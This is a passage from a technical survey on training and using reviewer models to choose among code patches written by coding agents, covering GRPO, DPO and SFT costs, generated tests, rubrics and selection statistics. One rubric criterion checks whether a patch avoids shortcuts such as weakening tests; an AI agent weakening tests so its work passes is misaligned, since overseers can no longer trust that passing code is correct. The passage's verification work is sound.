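| GRPO, up to 16,000 tokens | $7.81, 44.4% | $15.10, 65.1% | $36.99, 80.5% |
| GRPO, up to 8,000 tokens | $2.49, 42.6% | $7.18, 56.8% | $14.90, 68.9% |
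| GRPO, up to 4,000 tokens | $1.21, 37.8% | $3.56, 51.3% | $8.56, 62.7% |
| GRPO, brief explanations | $0.59, 35.4% | $2.07, 50.1% | $9.46, 54.3% |
| DPO | $5.95, 21.1% | $6.40, 55.9% | $7.09, 73.9% |
| RAFT | $4.17, 32.3% | $6.95, 52.7% | $12.91, 67.2% |

Training for 781 updates cost about $28,900 for the largest GRPO reviewer and about $5,500 for the largest DPO reviewer. Venkatkrishna and colleagues assumed a price of $10.60 per hour for each processor, so the ratio of GRPO's cost to DPO's, 5.2, is more useful than the dollar amounts. The ratio falls to 2.4 at 7 billion parameters and 1.3 at 1.5 billion, because creating the DPO pairs costs the same for every reviewer size.

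At 14 billion parameters, limiting GRPO's reasoning to 8,000 tokens is a poor way to save money, because GRPO then costs twice as much as DPO and is 5 points less accurate. At 7 billion, the two are about equal in cost and accuracy. At 1.5 billion, GRPO with this limit costs less than half as much as DPO and is twice as accurate.

A larger model trained with a cheaper method can also beat a smaller one trained with a more expensive method. The 14-billion-parameter DPO reviewer costs less than half as much to train as the 7-billion-parameter GRPO reviewer and scores 9 points higher. However, the larger model costs more to run on each candidate, which may outweigh the training savings if it has to review millions of them.

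The researchers also tried making four GRPO updates on each batch of reviews instead of one, so by the last update the reviews came from a slightly older version of the model. At 14 billion parameters, this cost $31.14 per update and gave an accuracy of 75.3%, only 1.4 points above DPO at more than four times the cost.

### SFT followed by RL on repository repairs

All of these programs were short. Hu and Chong trained a reviewer for repository repairs, first with SFT and then with RL. On 43,445 trajectories from new issues, its accuracy was 57% before training, 66% after SFT and 78% after RL.

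Always answering YES would score 66.2%, slightly more than the SFT model's 65.6%, so these figures are less impressive than they look. The untrained model almost did this, answering NO only 68 times. It was right 66.2% of the time when it gave a readable verdict, but its overall score was lower because it sometimes gave none.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the reviewer's accuracy on successes and on failures, is a fairer measure here because always answering YES scores only 50%. Calculated from the published counts, it is 64.9% for the SFT model and 74.7% for the RL model. SFT therefore taught the reviewer to tell successes from failures, and RL added about 10 points.

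The gain from RL varied with the source of the tasks:

| Source of tasks | Always YES | SFT, accuracy | RL, accuracy | SFT, balanced | RL, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 66.1% | 66.1% | 81.5% | 63.6% | 76.5% |
| SWE-rebench | 65.5% | 71.4% | 78.4% | 72.4% | 78.0% |
| R2E-Gym | 67.8% | 51.8% | 62.4% | 55.1% | 59.6% |
| All | 66.2% | 65.6% | 78.1% | 64.9% | 74.7% |

RL added 12.8 points of balanced accuracy on SWE-smith, 5.6 on SWE-rebench and 4.5 on R2E-Gym. SWE-smith supplied 59% of the test trajectories and consists largely of artificial bugs, so a team that reviews fixes to ordinary bugs may see a gain closer to 5 points than to 12.

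RL also used over ten times as much data as SFT and took 533 hours, compared with about 15 for SFT. Hu and Chong did not try RL without SFT, and they list it as future work. Their results show that a long RL stage improved this SFT model, but they do not show that RL makes better use of the same labels.

The team could run a control with fairly little compute by fine-tuning the model to answer YES or NO on the roughly 109,000 trajectories used for RL. Shum and colleagues, who trained a reviewer this way, found that selection improved as training data grew to about 25,000 trajectories. The SFT stage here used only 10,390, so some of the gain after that stage may simply come from more data.

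### RL with and without SFT

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a model with RL alone. Their 30-billion-parameter agent writes both a patch and a test, and the result of running the test is the verdict. Unlike a reviewer that only reads code, this method needs a working environment for every repository.

In the SFT stage, the agent learned to imitate 5,061 trajectories. In the RL stage, it earned rewards for correct patches and for tests that rejected wrong ones. The researchers created wrong patches by making small changes to the agent's patch, such as reversing a condition, and keeping the versions that failed the official tests. They also used wrong patches from the agent's other attempts.

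They then tested each version of the agent on the same collection of labelled repairs.

| Training | Wrong repairs rejected | Correct repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| SFT | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| SFT, then RL rewarding only correct patches | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| SFT, then full RL | 87.4% | 80.0% |

The full RL stage raised the share of wrong repairs the agent rejected from 73.0% to 87.4%, and the agent also accepted more correct repairs. RL that rewarded only correct patches produced about a third of the improvement in rejecting wrong repairs, so most of that improvement depended on rewarding the tests directly. The comparison is a little unfair to SFT, because the SFT examples covered the whole repair process and did not focus on catching wrong patches.

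The agent's tests accepted 27.0% of wrong repairs after SFT alone, 19.0% after RL alone, and 12.6% after both stages. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that the combination worked best because SFT made the agent's attempts more varied, which gave GRPO more groups with both good and bad outcomes to learn from.

The agent's tests caught a smaller share of real mistakes than of artificial ones. After RL, they rejected 91.0% of artificial faults of the kinds used in training, but 74.0% of wrong repairs from independent coding systems. After SFT, the figures were 80.0% and 62.0%, so the benefit of RL carried over to real mistakes. Only 41.7% of the held-out repairs that the RL-trained agent's tests accepted were correct, probably because few of the repairs were correct to begin with. After SFT, the figure was 26.8%.

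*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) also trained a test-writing agent with SFT and then GRPO. After training, the agent wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed on the reference patch for 62.2% of tasks, up from 22.2%. This increase covers both stages together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### When a teacher's reviews help more

SFT contributed more than RL in a study of models that review machine-learning code. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict whether a proposed change to a program would improve its results, leave them unchanged or make them worse. The labels came from running both versions, which takes a lot of computation because each run trains a machine-learning model.

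Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 11,000 reviews for the SFT stage. The researchers first withheld the outcome and kept a review if its prediction was right. If all eight attempts failed, they ruled out the most common wrong answer and had the model try eight more times. They revealed the outcome only if those attempts failed too, which happened for 24% of the examples. GRPO then used another 15,500 labelled examples, with rewards of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

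| Reviewer | Before training | SFT | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 41.3% | 55.6% | 60.7% |
| Qwen 3.5, 35B | 36.4% | 60.3% | 63.3% |

SFT added 14 points for the smaller reviewer and 24 for the larger one, while GRPO added 5 and 3. Gemini itself scored 46.6%, but the test set puts it at a disadvantage because its first eight attempts had all failed to predict the exact outcome, such as the size of the improvement, on about two thirds of the examples.

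RL could also make the reviewer much less accurate. In the main experiment, the reviewer compared the two programs on a fixed list of criteria before giving its verdict. When Bai and colleagues let the 9-billion-parameter model reason freely instead, its accuracy was 54.6% after SFT but only 40.3% after GRPO, slightly worse than before any training. After GRPO, its analyses became shorter and relied on superficial shortcuts. A team that uses RL should therefore keep the SFT version and compare the two on new problems.

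Training on a teacher model's explanations also worked better than RL in a study of models that judge spoken answers. *SageLM* (2025) reports that GRPO gave more accurate scores than SFT on labels alone, but SFT on labels with explanations from GPT-4 did better than both.

These results seem to conflict with two described earlier. SFT on stored reviews came last in the comparison of short programs, and training on 150,000 reviews by GPT-4o improved the *DARS* reviewers by less than one percentage point on average. Teacher quality may explain the difference. In the short-program comparison, the reviews came from models much like the reviewers. In *DARS*, two of the three reviewers were better judges than GPT-4o before training. Gemini, by contrast, was more accurate than the untrained models it taught. SFT on written reviews probably helps most when the teacher is clearly better than the student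 at judging without the test results.

Good examples can also teach a model much faster than rewards can. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), one pass of SFT on correct answers raised a 3-billion-parameter model's benchmark score from 0.311 to 0.785. After 15 GRPO updates without SFT, the score was 0.314. The task was not reviewing, and 15 updates is a very short run, but the result shows that RL may achieve little early on if the model starts with few successes.

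### Choosing a method

A sensible first step is to fine-tune a reviewer to answer YES or NO. This needs no teacher, the reviewer takes little compute to run, and both Pan et al. and Shum et al. improved patch selection this way. None of the code-review experiments above compares this method with RL on the same labels, so it should also be the baseline for any reviewer that takes more compute.

For a reviewer with about 1.5 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning, GRPO with an 8,000-token limit is the best choice. DPO without SFT is a poor choice at this size because the reviewer often fails to give a verdict. This advice rests only on the study by Venkatkrishna and colleagues. DPO may work better after SFT has taught a small model the required format. It improved the 4-billion-parameter reviewer that Gandhi and colleagues trained, although that reviewer guided agents rather than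 selecting patches.

At 7 billion parameters, GRPO is worth its higher cost if the budget allows. At 14 billion, DPO is the better starting point for most teams because it saves about four fifths of the training cost for a loss of 6.7 points of average accuracy. Again, only one study supports this advice, and it used short programs. No study here compares DPO with GRPO for reviewers of 30 billion parameters or more, so we don't know whether the gap keeps shrinking.

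In the same study, a 14-billion-parameter DPO reviewer costs about $5,500 and is a better purchase than a 7-billion-parameter GRPO reviewer at $11,800. With only about $1,600, the best option is a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO to give brief explanations. A team that already has suitable pairs of reviews can train with DPO for less than the study's price.

If a stronger model can write reviews, SFT on those reviews followed by RL is a good plan. This advice has broader support, because RL improved the SFT model in the studies by Hu and Chong, Mohsin and colleagues, and Bai and colleagues. However, only Mohsin and colleagues also tested RL alone, and their reviewer wrote tests. Before paying for thousands of reviews, a team should have the stronger model judge a few hundred labelled candidates without seeing their test results. If it judges them no better than the untrained reviewer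 does, its reviews are unlikely to be worth the money.

GRPO is the safer choice if the coder is likely to change after the reviewer's training ends. At 14 billion parameters, it beat DPO by 5.5 points on programs like those in training and by 9.3 points on programs by stronger coders. These results again come from a single study. The stronger coders were larger models from the same families, so the reviewer could do worse on programs by a completely different coder.

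When the coder changes, labeling its new programs may help the reviewer more than changing the training method. In *ExecuCritic*, where the reviewer keeps learning from the coder's latest programs, the rank correlation between its scores and the test results reportedly rose from 0.18 after initial SFT to 0.71, the figure questioned earlier. Changing the kind of work can matter even more than changing the coder. When Wang and colleagues applied a reviewer trained only on benchmark tasks to real coding sessions, it did no better than guessing. A team that moves a reviewer to a new coder or a new kind of task should first test it on a newly labeled sample, and retrain it if its accuracy has dropped.

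## Picking one solution from several

A trained reviewer gives scores or verdicts, but the developer still needs a procedure for using them to pick one patch. The details of that procedure can matter a lot. In one experiment described below, a badly chosen threshold lowered an agent's success rate by seven percentage points.

### From eight patches to one

A developer with eight patches for one bug starts by cleaning them. Some of the agent's runs end without a patch, and others leave behind scripts the agent wrote to reproduce the bug. The developer can discard empty patches and remove leftover scripts and edits to test files from the rest.

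Several of the remaining patches may be identical. The reviewer needs to read only one copy, but the number of copies is worth recording because agreement among attempts is a sign of correctness. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that uses no reviewer and picks the patch whose text is most similar to the others. With 16 patches by Qwen3-32B to choose from, this rule solved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 22.6% for a random choice.

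Next, the developer runs any tests the project already has. These can't show that the new bug is gone, but they can expose a patch that breaks an older feature. Running them on the original code first shows whether any already fail. If every patch fails a test that used to pass, the bug report may call for a change that makes the test obsolete, so a person should look at the test before rejecting all the patches.

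The reviewer then scores the remaining patches, and the one with the highest score is picked. Ties are common when the reviewer returns only "correct" or "incorrect". The probability it assigns to its verdict usually breaks them. If that probability isn't available, the patch with the most identical copies is a reasonable choice.

The developer can also submit no patch when the reviewer gives every candidate a low score. This makes sense when a person can take over the task, but a strict threshold also rejects correct patches. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured this loss on 492 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using recorded attempts by the R2E-Gym agent and a reviewer's estimate of the probability that each patch was correct. With one attempt per task, submitting only patches rated at 0.5 or higher lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the reviewer rejected some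 correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them.

The best threshold rose with the number of attempts. Using no threshold worked best with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. With two or more attempts, taking the patch with the highest score beat every threshold Iyengar tried. A threshold is therefore useful for deciding whether to submit anything, but a poor way to choose which patch to submit.

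### Scoring, comparing and reading lists

A reviewer can score patches one at a time, compare them in pairs, or read them all together. The number of calls differs greatly:

| Method | Calls for k patches | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each patch | k | 8 | 16 |
| Compare every pair once | k(k − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | k(k − 1) | 56 | 240 |
| Knockout tournament | k − 1 | 7 | 15 |
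| Groups of four, then a final | k/4 + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| One list | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The amount of text the reviewer reads matters as well as the number of calls. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reviewer used about 827,000 tokens to score 16 trajectories from the coding agent DeepSWE-Preview, about 52,000 each. Comparing every pair once would take about 12 million tokens. Reviewing all 16 in a single list would take about as many tokens as scoring them separately, but all the trajectories would have to fit in the context window at once. Comparing solutions in pairs or lists is therefore more practical when the reviewer reads only the patches.

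Comparisons can make up for this by being more accurate. Suppose one of eight patches is correct, and the reviewer picks it over any given wrong patch 94% of the time. In a knockout tournament, the correct patch has to win three rounds, which happens 83% of the time. If the reviewer compares every pair instead, the correct patch can lose once and still have the most wins, so it comes first about 93% of the time, assuming each of two wrong patches is equally likely to beat the other. Both figures also assume that the reviewer's errors are independent, but a reviewer that misreads the bug report may pick several wrong patches over the correct one.

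A list gives the reviewer context, which may explain why an untrained Qwen model judged patches better in groups of four than one at a time in the R4P experiments. But the order of the patches can affect the answer, and a long list leaves less room to examine each one. None of the studies described here compares all three methods using the same reviewer and patches. A sensible compromise is to score each patch separately and then compare every pair among the four highest-scoring ones, which takes 22 calls for 16 patches.

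### What an acceptance is worth

After RL, the reviewer that Hu and Chong trained accepted 85% of successful trajectories and 36% of failed ones. How far a developer can trust an acceptance from such a reviewer depends on the coder. The table shows what happens with 1,000 candidates:

| Candidates that are right | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Accepted candidates that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
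| 10% | 85 | 324 | 21% |
| 25% | 213 | 270 | 44% |
| 50% | 425 | 180 | 70% |

The reviewer makes the same kinds of mistakes in every row, but when few candidates are right, there are many more wrong ones it could accept.

The same numbers give an estimate of Best@k. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, τ the share of right candidates that the reviewer accepts, and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The chance that a candidate is both right and accepted is a = τp, and the chance that it is accepted at all is s = τp + f(1 − p). If the developer picks at random among the accepted candidates, and an empty list counts as a failure, Iyengar shows that the chance of success is

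$$S_k = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the reviewer accepts at least one candidate. The fraction a/s is the chance that an accepted candidate is right, and it is also the ceiling on success. With p = 25%, a is 0.2125 and s is 0.4825:

| Candidates (k) | At least one is right | The chosen one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 21% |
| 2 | 44% | 32% |
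| 4 | 68% | 41% |
| 8 | 90% | 44% |
| 16 | 99% | 44% |

Going from one candidate to four almost doubles the success rate, but going from eight to 16 adds almost nothing, because by then the reviewer nearly always accepts something, and more than half of what it accepts is wrong. If the reviewer rejects the whole batch, a random candidate from it has only a 7% chance of being right, so picking one anyway would rarely help.

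A reviewer that gives scores can do better than a random choice among accepted candidates, because the candidate with the highest score is more likely to be right than the average accepted one.

### Errors that repeat within a problem

The table is too optimistic because it treats every problem as equally hard. Suppose instead that half of the candidates are correct on half of the problems, and none are correct on the other half. The overall share of correct candidates is still 25%, but with many candidates the developer succeeds on about 70% of the easier problems and none of the others, which averages to 35% instead of 44%.

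Real results vary between problems in the same way. Llama-3-8B was correct on an average of 27% of its attempts at the MATH problems that Iyengar studied. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would include at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

The reviewer's errors also cluster. Six wrong patches for one bug may share the same misunderstanding, so a reviewer that accepts one is likely to accept them all. In the extreme case, the reviewer would accept every wrong candidate on 36% of the problems and none on the rest. Its average success would rise because it would reject every wrong candidate on the other 64%. But on the 36%, its choice would be right only 22% of the time, slightly less often than a random pick, and more candidates wouldn't help.

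Repeated reviews of the same patch have this problem too. If two reviews made independent errors, a patch that passed both would be correct 65% of the time in the 25% example. If the second review always repeats the first, the figure stays at 44%. R4P is closer to the second case, since it gave the same verdict in all 32 samples for 88.8% of patches. Using different models as reviewers doesn't fully solve the problem. In maths data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

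### When more candidates make the choice worse

If the developer picks at random among accepted candidates, the formula above implies that more candidates can't lower the success rate. This may not hold if the developer picks the candidate with the highest score. As the batch grows, that choice increasingly depends on the few candidates with extreme scores, and some of those may be wrong.

Suppose 3% of all candidates are wrong but get the very highest score. Another 20% are right and get the next highest. The other 77% get low scores, and about one in fifteen of them is right. The success rate then rises and falls:

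| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen candidate is right | 25% | 56% | 67% | 60% | 38% |

A batch of eight candidate solutions usually contains a correct one with a high score and no incorrect one with a deceptively high score. The chance of at least one such incorrect solution rises to 62% in a batch of 32.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, saw a similar decline when they chose programs by the number of generated tests passed. With Llama-3-70B writing the programs and Llama-3.1-70B writing the tests, accuracy fell when they sampled more programs. They suggest that large batches include more wrong programs that score well on the tests. A team can guard against this by measuring Best@k on labelled problems and using the k where it peaks.

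### Tests written by a model

Generated tests add evidence that doesn't depend on how a patch looks. In Ma and colleagues' method, a model reads the problem and a candidate program and writes many unit tests. The method runs every candidate on every test and picks the one that passes the most. No single test has to be right, because a wrong test often fails good and bad programs alike, so it has little effect on the ranking.

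CodeRM-8B is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to write tests for code. To create its training data, a larger model first wrote tests for problems with known solutions. The researchers kept the tests that the known solution passed, then removed those that also accepted wrong programs. They used the remaining tests for supervised fine-tuning.

Combining many tests reduces mistakes overall, but it also lets more wrong programs through. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, a single test from CodeRM-8B rejected 38.6% of correct programs and accepted 11.2% of wrong ones. With 100 tests combined, 22.7% of correct programs were rejected and 16.5% of wrong ones were accepted.

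Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, used RL to train a much smaller test writer, with 0.6 billion parameters. The reward penalises tests if they crash or if the correct program fails them. For tests that the correct program passes, the reward grows with the share of the code's branches that they run. The table gives the paper's success rates with each test writer.

| Coder and benchmark | Random choice | CodeRM-8B | CVeDRL |
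|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HumanEval+ | 53.4% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval+ | 82.6% | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, MBPP+ | 49.2% | 66.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MBPP+ | 71.3% | 75.2% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 11.7% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, LiveCodeBench | 34.9% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

The smaller model's tests were valid far more often. On HumanEval+, the correct program passed 86% of them, compared with 33% of CodeRM-8B's. But this made little difference to selection, where the smaller model led by at most 1.8 points. One reason may be that voting already cancels out many invalid tests. Another may be that the reward gives no credit for rejecting wrong programs, which a selector must do.

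The main benefit of the smaller model is that it needs less compute. Its results levelled off after about ten tests. It was about 2.7 times as fast as CodeRM-8B, taking 0.66 seconds per iteration against 1.78. Shi and colleagues report an improvement of more than 20 times, but that figure is for tokens per second divided by the number of parameters.

A fixed set of tests also becomes less informative as coding models improve, because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, using the original tests for selection and the extended ones to decide which programs were right. Of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, 1.5% passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o.

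All of these results are for short programs. On repository tasks, poor tests can be worse than none. *ExecCritic* (Tao et al.) uses generated tests to guide repairs rather than to choose among patches. Tests from an untrained Qwen model lowered the repair agent's success rate from 61.2% to 57.3%, while tests written by GPT-5.6 raised it from 61.2% to 65.3%.

### Combining tests with a reviewer

Tests and reviewers fail in different ways. Several patches often pass the same tests, so the tests can't separate them. A reviewer can, but an agent's confident remarks may mislead it. The R2E-Gym and DeepSWE agents therefore use both, in four stages:

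1. The reviewer scores every trajectory, and the better half go forward.
2. The project's existing tests expose patches that break older features.
3. A model writes new tests for the bug, and the patches run on them.
4. Among the patches that remain, the one with the highest reviewer score wins.

In a comparison by Sun and colleagues, this procedure raised R2E-Gym's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 34.4% to 49.4% and DeepSWE's from 42.2% to 59.0%, with 16 attempts per task. R2E-Gym's reviewer alone had reached only 42.8% with 26 attempts, so the tests probably added several points. When Han and colleagues repeated the procedure on newly sampled attempts, DeepSWE scored about the same (59.3%), but R2E-Gym scored about three points lower (46.6%), which is a reason to be careful with small gains elsewhere.

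### Checklists and untrained judges

A developer without tests might read the surrounding code, list what a good fix must do, and check each patch against the list. To automate this, Raghavendra and colleagues have Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the repository and write a checklist, or rubric, usually with about 20 criteria. These cover which files the patch should change, whether it meets the request, whether it avoids shortcuts such as weakening tests, and how the code should behave when it runs. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3.

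GPT-5 then marks each criterion as met or not for every patch, without running any code. The patch's score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where w_i is the weight of a criterion and s_i is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. If five criteria have weights 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and a patch misses only the one with weight 2, its score is 8/10, or 0.8.

The table compares this with other ways of choosing among 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. None of the methods uses the agent's trajectory.

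| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch by Claude | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 scores each patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect selector | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Rubrics did best with both coders and were the cheapest method that explores the repository. They cost about $0.29 per task, compared with $0.52 for generated tests and $0.74 for comparing patches with Claude's. Most of that $0.29 goes to writing the rubric, so the cost rises very little with the number of patches.

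Reading the repository makes the criteria more specific. For one bug, the rubric required the patch to add a particular method to a particular class, while a rubric written from the bug report alone required only a change to the code that handles relational operators. Rubrics written from the bug report alone scored 4.0 points lower with Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points lower with Qwen3-Coder.

Specific criteria can also be too strict, because a bug may have several good fixes. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 examine cases where a patch passed the benchmark's tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of the reasons for the low scores as useful, such as a missing edge case, and the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise of little use.

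GPT-5's scores are the best evidence here on using a strong model as a judge without extra training. Given only the bug report and the patch, GPT-5 closed half of the gap between random choice and a perfect selector for Qwen3-32B, and 41% of it for Qwen3-Coder. It also beat generated tests for both coders. A judge like this is worth trying before training a reviewer, and DeepSeek R1 was also a hard baseline to beat in the *DARS* experiments.

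Models can be trained to write rubrics. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 2,000 of Claude's rubric-writing trajectories, and fine-tuned a second copy to answer YES or NO on 4,696 labelled patches. The rubric writer led to better selections. But elsewhere in the paper, GPT-5 scores patches against the rubrics. If it did so here too, the rubric-based selections also relied on a much stronger model, and the YES-or-NO selections did not.

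### Predicted test reports

*SWE-World* reports the largest gain from selection in this section. Its reviewer predicts a test report for each patch and then a verdict. Sun and colleagues run it three times on each of eight candidate patches and choose the patch with the highest average verdict. This raised their agent's success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. R2E-Gym's reviewer reached 59.4% and the SWE-Gym verifier reached 59.6% on the same kind of attempts.

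These figures aren't comparable as measures of selection skill, because only the *SWE-World* reviewer reads the hidden tests and the reference patch. Much of its nine-point lead may come from this extra information.

Writing the report helped the model use the information it had. In a smaller experiment with 4,000 training examples, reasoning before the verdict raised its accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. Repeating the report three times for each patch may add little, because the paper gives a sampling temperature of 0 for these runs, which would make the three reports nearly identical.

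### Reviewing fewer candidates

Reviewing can take as many tokens as coding. Generating 16 DeepSWE trajectories takes about 850,000 tokens per task, and the four-stage procedure uses about a million more to choose among them. The reviewer, which reads every trajectory in the first stage, uses about 80% of the tokens spent on choosing.

*LatentSift* replaces this first reading with a filter that uses no extra tokens. While a model writes, it computes lists of numbers, called hidden states, that represent the text so far. Han and colleagues saved these states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed training trajectories. For each step of a new trajectory, the filter measures whether the agent's states are closer to those from successes or from failures, and gives later steps more weight. It combines this measure with a small trained model's score and keeps the better half of the trajectories.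 The reviewer then reads only those that also pass the tests.

| Agent | Reviewer reads all 16 | Tokens | LatentSift filters first | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 59.3% | 1,035,000 | 60.1% | 392,000 |
| R2E-Gym | 46.6% | 600,000 | 47.7% | 305,000 |
| CWM | 54.2% | 930,000 | 54.2% | 467,000 |

The filter cut the tokens by about half or more without lowering the success rate. The improvements of four tasks out of 500 for DeepSWE and six for R2E-Gym could be chance. For R2E-Gym, a better reviewer would have helped more than the filter, since DeepSWE's reviewer reached 49.7% on the same attempts.

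Discarding half of the candidates rarely removes every correct patch. When a DeepSWE batch contained a correct patch, the filter kept at least one 97.7% of the time, and even a random filter did so 93.2% of the time. Some simple rules also come close. Keeping the half with the fewest steps gave 47.6% for R2E-Gym, almost the same as LatentSift, but only 58.4% for DeepSWE.

The filter needs access to the coder's hidden states, so it doesn't work with models a team can use only through a company's service. That team can still save tokens by running the tests first and having the reviewer read only the trajectories whose patches pass.

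### Another sample or another check

A fixed compute budget can go toward more candidates or more reviews of each one. Suppose generating a candidate and reviewing it once each use one unit, which is roughly true of tokens for DeepSWE. The table assumes the same reviewer as before and that 25% of candidates are correct. When a candidate gets three reviews, the majority decides.

| Budget | Candidates | Reviews of each | Success if errors are independent | Success if reviews always agree |
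|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 23% | 21% |
| 16 | 8 | 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 16 | 4 | 3 | 47% | 41% |

With a small budget, a second candidate helps much more than extra reviews, because a single candidate is usually wrong. With a larger budget, the success rate is already close to the limit set by the reviewer's accuracy, and only better reviewing can raise that limit. Extra reviews raise it only if they sometimes correct the first review.

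Iyengar gives an exact condition for when extra reviews do harm. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of right and wrong candidates that one review accepts, and T_k and F_k the shares that a majority of k reviews accepts. Extra reviews lower the ceiling if

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

Taking a majority vote over several reviews does harm if it increases the acceptance of wrong candidates by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. This can happen when most reviews make the same mistake, because the vote then makes a frequent error almost certain.

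Data from eight language-model judges show both outcomes, though the tasks were maths and science questions, not code. On the maths questions, with nine judgements instead of one, the judges accepted wrong answers 1.05 times as often and right answers 1.03 times as often, and the success rate hardly changed. On the science questions, they accepted wrong answers a quarter less often, and the success rate rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates and by 4.8 with 64.

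Some of the samples can come from a second coder, but this helps less when both models tend to fail on the same problems, as Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B do on MATH. Mixing their answers raised the share of problems with a correct candidate by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

Because the best split varies so much, Iyengar recommends choosing it from a small labelled trial, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task. In tests on maths, science and code, splits chosen this way came within 0.8 points of the best possible setting on new problems. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest coder, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

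A team that would otherwise pick at random among accepted candidates can also save money by sampling one candidate at a time and stopping at the first acceptance, because later accepted candidates are no more likely to be right. On competition problems, with the example tests as the check, this cost 5% to 25% less and gave nearly the same success rate. Spending the savings on problems that had no accepted candidate yet raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. Stopping early doesn't suit a reviewer that gives scores, since a later candidate may score higher.

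## Testing a reviewer before relying on it

Before relying on a reviewer, a team needs a test set of candidate solutions, labelled by running tests, for problems the reviewer never saw in training. One test set is enough for all the checks below. A reviewer can pass some checks and fail others, since one that picks good solutions may still give scores that are useless for other purposes.

### Selection against three baselines

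The most direct check is Best@k, compared with random choice and a perfect selector. The share of the gap that the reviewer closes is

$$\frac{\text{Best@}k - \text{random choice}}{\text{Pass@}k - \text{random choice}}$$

This share makes results easier to compare across coders. The SWE-Gym verifier picked a correct patch on 32.0% of tasks, closing 51% of the gap between random choice and a perfect selector. The best reviewer from Venkatkrishna and colleagues picked a correct program on 24.8% of LiveCodeBench problems, but it closed 87% of the gap, since random choice scores 15.6% on those problems and a perfect selector 26.2%.

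The third baseline is a strong general-purpose model not trained as a reviewer. DeepSeek R1, for example, beat most of the fine-tuned *DARS* reviewers. If a trained reviewer can't beat such a model, the only reason to use it is its lower running cost.

### Correct and incorrect candidates separately

Overall accuracy can hide the fact that a reviewer accepts nearly everything, as Hu and Chong's test set showed. A team should therefore report the share of correct candidates the reviewer accepts and the share of incorrect ones it rejects.

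The share of readable verdicts also belongs in the report, because some metrics skip unreadable ones. The smallest DPO reviewer in the study by Venkatkrishna and colleagues scored highest for its size at ranking near misses, although only 49% of its verdicts on them were readable. The ranking metric counted each missing verdict as a tie, which lowered the reviewer's score very little.

### AUC and calibration error on eight patches

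Suppose two reviewers, P and Q, each score four patches for two bugs:

| Bug | Test result | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | Pass | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Fail | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 1 | Fail | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Pass | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2 | Pass | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 2 | Fail | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Fail | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Both reviewers give their highest score to a passing patch on both bugs, so both have a Best@4 of 100%.

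AUC compares every passing patch with every failing one, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. P scores the passing patch higher in 15 of them, so its AUC is 15/16, or 0.94. The exception is a passing patch scored 0.40 against a failing one scored 0.60. Q scores the passing patch higher in 11 pairs, for an AUC of 0.69.

To calculate calibration error, we sort the patches into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its patches that pass:

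$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{share passing}_m - \text{average score}_m\right|$$

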